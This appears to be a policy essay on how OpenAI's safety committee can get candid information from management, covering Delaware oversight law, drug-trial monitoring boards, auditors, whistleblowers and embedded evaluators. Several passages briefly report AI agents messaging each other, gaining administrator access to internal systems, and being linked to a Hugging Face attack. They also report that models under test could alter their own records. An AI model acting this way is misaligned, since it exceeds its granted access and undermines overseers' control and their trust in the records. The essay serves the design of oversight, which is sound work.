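The ruling gives a committee member a good reason to refuse to vote on a model after a short oral briefing. That reason is weaker now than it was in 1985, because in 1986 Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness. A director's expertise may also affect liability. In a 2004 case about Emerging Communications, the Court of Chancery held a director with specialised financial knowledge liable for approving a price he had reason to know was unfair. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano might similarly find it harder than other directors to defend relying on an obviously weak evaluation.

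### Boards with no system for hearing about safety

Directors must also make sure information can reach them. Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board’s Response to Red Flags* gives the two ways to show that a board failed in this duty. Either the directors "utterly failed" to set up a reporting system, or they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

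*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was about Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Management had received worrying test results, but nothing in the board's minutes showed that the directors had heard about them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that sold only ice cream.

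The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on occasional reports that management chose to send. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

OpenAI already has a safety committee that receives briefings, so a claim that it had no system at all would probably fail. The law requires only a good-faith effort to have a system, which is much less than requiring one that works well. A committee that heard about every launch but few incidents could well meet the standard.

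Blue Bell's stockholders used board minutes they had obtained by inspecting company records. In 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which generally limits such inspections to formal documents, including minutes and the materials directors received. Stockholders could still show that a danger never appeared in a committee's papers, but they would have a harder time getting the emails showing that an executive knew about it, at least before they sued.

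### Officers who see a warning sign

The most direct authority on an executive's duty to report problems is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Stockholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored sexual harassment and committed it himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. They must try in good faith to set up ways of learning about problems in their area, and either address the warning signs they see or report them upward.

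Laster partly based this on the law of agency. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows, or should know, his principal would want, unless doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else. The head of safety testing at an AI company would therefore have to report a serious finding even if no director had asked. An officer in another department has less responsibility, though Bainbridge (2023) notes that an especially egregious warning sign might require even that officer to report it.

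To win such a case, stockholders have to prove bad faith, which means the officer knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously failed to act. Missing a problem he should have noticed isn't enough. OpenAI's staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 and didn't understand their significance would not meet this standard, but an officer who understood the danger and removed it from a board paper to protect a launch date might. Releasing a risky model may not count as misconduct at all, since it can be legal. A case would be easier if the omission had also led the company to break a safety law.

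Laster's opinion also discusses a 2005 case that is closer to AI safety. Officers of Tower Air, an airline, allegedly did nothing when the company's safety director told them about maintenance problems. A federal appeals court wrote that "lives are on the line" and let the claim over their inaction proceed. But in a footnote, the judges said they were "less sure" about the claim that the officers had failed to tell the directors, and they left that question open.

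The *McDonald's* ruling was a trial court's decision, and Bainbridge considers it arguably unprecedented. It also didn't lead to a judgment against Fairhurst. Stockholders who sue on a company's behalf (a derivative suit) normally have to ask the board to sue first or show that asking would be futile. The McDonald's stockholders argued that it would be futile because the directors faced liability themselves and so couldn't judge the matter fairly. But the Delaware Court of Chancery had meanwhile dismissed the claims against the directors, so its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) ended the case against Fairhurst as well in March 2023.

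Directors whom an officer has thoroughly deceived are unlikely to be liable themselves, so a court will probably trust them to decide whether to sue the officer. If they decline to sue because they want to avoid a public fight, stockholders may have no way to continue the case.

### Hiding a plan from someone who could stop it

Some Delaware cases are closer to the problem of a safety veto, because the people making a decision hid it from someone who could have blocked it.

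In *VGS v. Castiel* (2000), one of a company's three managers controlled 75% of it. Without telling him, the other two approved in writing a merger that essentially swapped his majority stake with the minority owner's. He could have removed one of them if he had known. The Court of Chancery held that they had breached their duty of loyalty to him and that the merger was invalid. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), directors called a special meeting and issued shares that took away a fellow director's voting control. He too could have prevented this by removing directors if he had known, and the court set the decision aside.

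The Delaware Supreme Court's *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (2014) limited these rulings, which otherwise seem promising for a safety committee that management has bypassed. Eldon Klaassen had founded the software company Allegro and held most of its common stock. By mid-October 2012, the four other directors had decided to replace him as chief executive at the regular board meeting on 1 November. They didn't warn him because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the company's bank accounts, intellectual property and staff. One of them also gave him a false reason for inviting the company's lawyer.

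Klaassen argued that he should have had notice of the plan. The court disagreed because Delaware doesn't require notice of regular meetings, and so doesn't require notice of their agendas, unless the company's own rules do. *Adlerstein* was different because it involved a special meeting, and the court limited *VGS* to its own facts.

Klaassen's complaint about deception also failed, for another reason. Delaware law distinguishes void decisions, which never had any legal effect and normally can't be rescued by later consent, from voidable ones, which stand unless a court sets them aside. A court may refuse to set a voidable decision aside if the person complaining waited too long or behaved as if he accepted it. The court held that deceiving a director makes a board decision voidable at most. Klaassen had helped his successor settle in, negotiated a consulting job, and joined a committee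 on the basis that he was no longer chief executive. He didn't sue until June 2013, and the court found that he had acquiesced, regardless of what he privately thought.

A committee that discovers it approved a model on false information should object in writing at once. If it knows all the important facts and keeps approving updates to the model, a court could decide that it has acquiesced in the release. But acquiescence requires full knowledge, so the committee wouldn't lose its claim while management was still hiding the facts.

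The court in *Klaassen* did not approve of lying to directors. In the later Bäcker case, the trial judge found a board's decisions invalid because one director had deceived another to get a quorum, and the Delaware Supreme Court (2021) upheld that result. According to the law firm Morris James, the Supreme Court left open whether the decisions were void or only voidable.

Special meetings have stricter rules. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO*, *Klaassen* strongly implies that directors must get advance notice of the specific items for a special meeting, although the court didn't have to decide this. Calling a meeting "regular" may not exempt it. In a dispute at Altumind, described in Mondaq's *Bait and Switch Board Meetings*, the court treated a meeting as special because the president had called it ad hoc and it was the board's first in three years.

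If a safety committee meets on the first Tuesday of every month, the default rule for boards probably wouldn't entitle members to know beforehand that a release is on the agenda. To get that warning, the committee would need to put a notice period in its charter. Executives must still give the committee the material facts once it has to decide, and members who learn of a release only at the meeting can refuse to vote that day.

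### A committee member outside the operating company

Most of these duties apply between a company's officers and its own board. Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but the operating company owns the models and test records and employs most of the people who produce them. As a director, he can inspect the nonprofit's records, but that generally doesn't give him a personal right to inspect the company's. His access to the company's records depends largely on the contractual rights in the memorandum with California's attorney general.

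An executive who works only for the company owes his duty of candour to the company and its directors. He might have to brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) because the company promised that he would, but he doesn't personally owe the committee that duty. Sam Altman, however, sat on the boards of both the company and the nonprofit when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so he owed the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, candour as a fellow director. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court faulted two directors who served both a parent company and its subsidiary. They had used the subsidiary's data to write a study for the parent and kept the study from the subsidiary's other directors.

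The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires people who sit on both OpenAI boards to take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, so the operating company helps teach directors what they owe the nonprofit.

The nonprofit has much more power than any one committee member. It can appoint and remove the company's directors. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about which services and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, including employees and research, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The nonprofit also owns stock, so it has a stockholder's right to inspect records. If management refused a reasonable request from Kolter, his best option would probably be to ask the nonprofit's board to use these powers.

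The committee's approval right rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the company. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down an agreement that gave a company's founder approval rights over many board decisions. The legislature responded that year by allowing companies to make such agreements with their stockholders, which should make the committee's right harder to challenge on the same ground.

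The contract's usefulness depends on what management did. If the company released a model without asking for a required approval, the nonprofit could claim a breach without proving that anyone lied or acted in bad faith. If the committee approved the release on incomplete papers, the company would reply that it had the approval. The nonprofit would then have to show that the contract required fuller information or that someone had misled the committee. Outsiders can't tell how hard this would be without seeing the contract.

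### Who could sue

| Who | What they would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | The company broke the approval contract | Its directors may also sit on the company's board |
| The company | An officer breached his duties, usually through disloyalty or bad faith | Its board has to want to sue its own executive |
| A stockholder on the company's behalf | The same, and that asking the board to sue would be futile | Any damages go to the company |
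| A state attorney general | OpenAI broke the memorandum or charity law | The office has to find out first |
| One committee member | A proper purpose for inspecting the nonprofit's records | This gets documents, not a halt to the release |

The nonprofit is the most natural plaintiff, but it might be reluctant to sue. The memorandum required only that, within a year, it have at least one director besides the SSC's chair who did not also sit on the company's board. If the rest served on both boards, most of the people voting on a lawsuit would be directors of the company being sued.

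A committee member probably couldn't sue alone on the nonprofit's behalf. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on a company's behalf, partly because stockholders could do so. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so a court might rule differently.

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares, with a lower threshold for some listed companies. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer cited an estimate of $200 billion for the nonprofit's stake alone, according to The Mendocino Voice. On that estimate, 2% of the whole company would be worth more than $4 billion, and few people who own that much of OpenAI would want to delay its products.

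Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general could ask for an order against OpenAI. The memorandum doesn't say what should happen if the company releases a model without the committee's review.

Lawsuits work best before the decision takes effect. The Macmillan ruling stopped a deal that hadn't closed. In *Haley*, the merger closed in January 2016, and the Supreme Court didn't decide until June 2020 that the case could go forward. Klaassen's case ended 16 months after his removal, and about half of that time passed before he sued. Waiting to sue can also defeat a claim, as it did in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI.

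A judge can act within days in an emergency, but only if someone knows there is something to stop. Even the right ruling has less effect on a model than on a merger or a dismissal. If a court declares that Klaassen is still chief executive, he keeps the post, but if it voids a decision to release open weights, thousands of people may still have the files. A judge could order a model that runs on the company's own servers to be taken offline, though that wouldn't undo any attack it had already helped with.

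The approval contract could reduce the delay by setting the remedy in advance. For example, it could require the company to take a hosted model offline within 24 hours if the SSC finds that a required result was missing from its papers, and to keep it offline until the committee has voted again. The nonprofit might still need a court if the company refused, but the judge would only have to decide whether the result was missing. The contract could also require the responsible officer to sign a statement that the papers include every material result he knows of. A false statement would make it much easier to prove that he had acted in bad faith.

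## Information that reaches a committee without passing through management

The employee who told an OpenAI director about the GPT-4 test in India was an independent channel, a route by which information reaches a committee without management selecting or editing it. The directors had not arranged this, and they might not have heard about the test if the employee had not spoken up.

A committee can set up such channels itself, and several are better than one if they don't share a weak point. Suppose four channels each have a 20% chance of revealing a result that management is hiding. If they are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is 59%. In the earlier example with a penalty, the chief executive did better to disclose when the chance of discovery was above 50%. But if all four channels rely on the same few employees, whom management chose, the chance could stay close to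 20%.

### How drug trials keep the sponsor out of the room

Large drug trials have for decades had a well-developed way of getting information to a committee without going through management. The company that pays for a trial, called the sponsor, wants its drug to succeed. While the trial is running, neither the sponsor nor the doctors should know which group of patients is doing better, because knowing could affect how they treat people and record results. But someone has to check whether the drug is killing patients, so that job goes to a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians.

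1. Before the trial starts, a charter sets out how often the committee meets, what it will see and roughly what would lead it to recommend stopping.
2. A statistician with no other role in the trial gets the raw data and the list of who received which treatment, and works out the results for each group.
3. In an open session, the sponsor's staff report on recruitment and data quality, without results by group.
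4. The sponsor's staff leave. In the closed session, the committee goes through the results for each group with the independent statistician.
5. The committee tells the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. If the advice is to continue, it normally keeps the figures to itself.

In December 2006 such a committee told Pfizer to stop a trial of torcetrapib, an experimental cholesterol drug. Among about 15,000 patients, 82 of those taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of those not taking it. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on torcetrapib, and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier. The company ended the trial and abandoned the drug within a day. The committee could only advise, so it had less formal power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but it had its own figures, which Pfizer could hardly dispute.

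It's hard to know how well these committees work in general, because their closed sessions are confidential. Sponsors also keep a good deal of influence because they usually choose and pay the members and the statistician, draft the charter, and decide which outcomes the trial records.

Merck's VIGOR trial of the painkiller Vioxx is an example to avoid. A Merck statistician presented the unblinded results to the trial's safety board. NPR reported in 2006 that the board's chair and his wife had owned about $73,000 of Merck stock, and that he signed a consulting contract with the company around the time the trial ended. By November 1999, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on the older drug naproxen. The board let the trial continue. It could reasonably have thought that naproxen was protecting people's hearts, which was also Merck's explanation. Merck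 withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

A monitoring board can also catch a sponsor's selective reporting. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's board had seen newer data, and it wrote to the company and to US government agencies that the announcement might have used outdated information. One of the agencies made this public within a day. Three days after its first announcement, AstraZeneca reported 76%. The difference was small, and the company said the first figure came from an analysis planned in advance. The board noticed the problem because it had its own copy of the data, and the public heard about it because the board also reported to the agencies.

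An AI company can't copy the blinding, since its engineers run the tests and need the results to fix the model. Trials also mostly count predefined outcomes, whereas much AI testing involves working out what to look for. But an analyst outside management could prepare the committee's evidence from the raw test records, and the directors could discuss it with the analyst after the executives leave. This would work particularly well for a list of required tests.

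### Staff for the committee

Such an analyst would need an employer other than management. Under paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI's operating company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. A Support and Services Agreement will set out the details, and the company can't end it without the nonprofit's written consent. But any access to advanced research has to preserve the value of the intellectual property, and management might cite this condition to refuse the SSC its own copies of sensitive records.

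Employees whom a committee borrows from the company are less independent of management than the committee's own staff would be. An engineer on loan still depends on management for promotion and probably expects to return to their old job.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the committee would need to be well-resourced to be effective. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The services agreement isn't public, so the SSC may have more help than outsiders know.

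Testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI nonprofit and the company, suggests that the committee has no analysts of its own. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it didn't, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research and not oversight, but if the committee had its own analysts and Taylor was proud of them, he would probably have mentioned them.

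The nonprofit could easily afford analysts. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and ten analysts at $1 million each would cost at most 1% of that.

Paul Christiano can do some of the analysis himself. He also has a post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. The recusal is proper, but the committee therefore can't use him to find out what government testers know.

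Audit committees at listed US companies have much firmer rights. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets them hire their own lawyers and advisers, and requires the company to pay whatever the committee decides is appropriate. The outside auditor reports directly to the committee. A safety committee's charter could copy these rules almost word for word.

### Access to systems and test records

An analyst with read-only access to test logs, monitoring alerts and incident reports could check a paper without asking management for anything. Nobody would edit the records on the way to the committee, but staff would still decide what to record. The records would also lack alerts from monitors that weren't running, as in the Hugging Face case.

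Records can also disappear, as the agents' message board did during a server repair. According to Not For Private Gain, agents in the same episode gained administrator access to some of the company's internal systems. The committee's copy of the records should therefore be stored where neither executives nor the models under test can alter it.

Reading everything is not feasible. OpenAI's monitor put serious flags on 34 of Astra's 54,218 simulated coding tasks. An analyst who read 500 of the tasks at random would have a 27% chance of finding at least one of the 34. Reading 5,000 would raise the chance to 96% but could take months. Direct access is more useful for checking specific claims, such as whether a test ran at all and whether its score matches the one in the paper.

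### Employees who speak to directors

Private meetings with safety staff are the easiest way for directors to learn about concerns that logs won't show, such as a researcher's view that the company is testing for the wrong danger. These meetings work badly if management picks the staff or can learn what each of them said.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing a memo with board members. In the memo, he argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. By his account, he first showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, and shared it with a couple of board members several weeks later, after a major security incident.

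OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked a planning document by sending it to three outside researchers for comments, but that the company told him his security memo was why it fired him instead of just warning him. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of a security incident, which she said OpenAI had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined. He placed the incident after his memo, so they may have been talking about different events.

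Bourgeois' reported reply addresses the firing but not the earlier warning. The warning matters more for a safety committee because, if it happened as Aschenbrenner described, any colleague who heard about it would hesitate to contact a director.

A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputes this and said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. In its November lawsuit, California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's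 *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on that accusation.

California law now gives some employees a way to get safety concerns to directors without knowing one personally. Since January 2026, SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, has required large developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously. The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. Zico Kolter should see these reports too, because he has a right to the safety information that OpenAI's directors get.

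But a quarter can be too long to wait. If someone had filed a report when OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on 12 May, the directors might lawfully not have received it until after the July attack on Hugging Face. A committee could ask to see such reports on the day they are filed.

Departing safety researchers have less to fear from management, so the committee could offer to speak privately with each of them. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. It isn't public whether anyone from the SSC spoke to him about his reasons.

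### Internal auditors who report to the board

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes a more permanent channel. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They are organisationally independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Schuett argues that they could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that auditors add friction, may miss bad practices and can come under management's control.

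A well-known success occurred at WorldCom, an American telephone company. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom soon disclosed $3.8 billion of improper entries.

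Cooper could compare WorldCom's books with accounting rules. An auditor at an AI company could similarly show that staff had skipped a required test, but would find it much harder to show that a test was too easy.

Reporting to the board can make auditors more timid. In an experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), internal auditors gave lower estimates of fraud risk when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. They felt more personally threatened by giving the committee a high estimate. A safety committee might reduce this fear by setting the chief auditor's pay itself and requiring its consent before the chief auditor can be dismissed.

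### DeepMind Health's reviewers

In 2016 DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, appointed nine public figures as unpaid outside reviewers of its medical division, DeepMind Health. Led by the former MP Julian Huppert, they were to examine the division's work and publish an annual report. DeepMind Health was developing Streams, an app that warned doctors about kidney injuries. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given the division the records of about 1.6 million patients.

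The reviewers did criticise the company that had chosen them. Their first report, in July 2017, said the original agreement with the Royal Free lacked clarity. That month, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the hospitals had broken the law by sharing the records. The reviewers could not have prevented the breach, because the sharing began before their appointment. In 2018 they raised concerns about how independent DeepMind Health could be of Alphabet, its parent company.

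That November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. The reviewers had no veto and no formal link to a board committee that had one, so they depended on publicity. The company could also get rid of the panel by reorganising. An outside reviewer would be safer with a fixed term that only the safety committee could end early.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much of the access that employees have. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

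Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Six people from METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that employees may otherwise share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto what METR publishes, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

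OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, on tighter terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees the team can speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If any other employee contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

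Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

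The agreements differ in who gets the findings:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The public, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anthropic, and the public if Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures | The public, in two reports that OpenAI can ask to redact |
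| Transluce | OpenAI | How good the company's own alignment tests are | OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week project. METR will also study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

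Neither company seems to have announced a way for these evaluators to report directly to the directors who oversee safety. Directors can read the public reports, but OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused, but readers won't know what was left out.

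The SSC could hear the evaluators' full findings. Its members already see confidential information, so OpenAI's reasons for redacting a public report don't apply to a private meeting with Kolter and Christiano. Giving each evaluator a right to brief the committee without executives present would compromise very little of the company's secrecy. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions. The SSC is an obvious place to send those findings because it can stop a release.

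### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers an outside auditor and a board committee, but apparently leaves open whether the auditor reports to the committee or to management. If a company's executives hire the auditor, set the scope of the audit and receive the first draft, the auditor's report will be another paper that management has had a chance to influence before the committee sees it.

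OpenAI presents its four assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the two pledges could produce one set of evaluators rather than two. This would be acceptable if they reported to the SSC, but a committee that expected a separate auditor to check the evaluators' work wouldn't get one.

### Too much to read

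Independent sources give part-time directors more to read. If four evaluators each sent a 60-page report, a director who takes two minutes a page would need another eight hours. The committee's own analyst could summarise the reports, though this summary, like one from management, would leave things out. But the analyst would have no stake in a launch, and the directors could replace an analyst who misled them.

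Evaluators can be overwhelmed too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. His point is plausible, though his firm sells security services and he may be inclined to see a need for more testing. METR's reports to a committee should list what its staff didn't have time to examine, or directors may assume the staff checked everything.

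### Leaks

Companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described talks about having employees watch embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An employee in the room would probably discourage other staff from speaking freely. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

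Disclosing unfinished results can do damage as well. In 2015 the drug company Orexigen revealed early results from a heart safety trial of its diet pill Contrave in a patent filing. After a quarter of the planned number of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths, patients on the drug appeared to have a 41% lower risk. At the halfway point the difference was only 12%, which could easily have been chance. The disclosure caused the trial to end before it could show whether the drug was safe for the heart. A safety committee should still see early results, but should keep them confidential until staff have repeated the test.

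### Evaluators who depend on the company

An outside source of information can gradually lose its independence from the company it is supposed to check. Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Nonprofits in Anthropic's planned pilots would use their own funding, but they would still depend on the company for access, and a nonprofit that publishes harsh findings may worry that it won't be invited back.

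Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have not always been independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to investigate why it had missed the warning signs. His 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks, even though they worked for a regulator. One employee told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. If the SSC chose and paid the evaluators and replaced them every year or two, they would have less reason to please management, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

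### Less candid executives

Executives who think the committee is investigating them may volunteer less, in line with the earlier finding that tougher boards may be told less. Lawyers might also advise executives to say less to an SSC analyst, because the analyst's notes about an incident could become evidence in a lawsuit. The California Attorney General, for example, is suing the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, and alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

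If executives stop sharing information, the committee can still get from logs and evaluators much of what management would have reported about tests and incidents. It is far less likely to learn from these sources that the chief executive is thinking of launching a month early, and may find out only if he mentions it.
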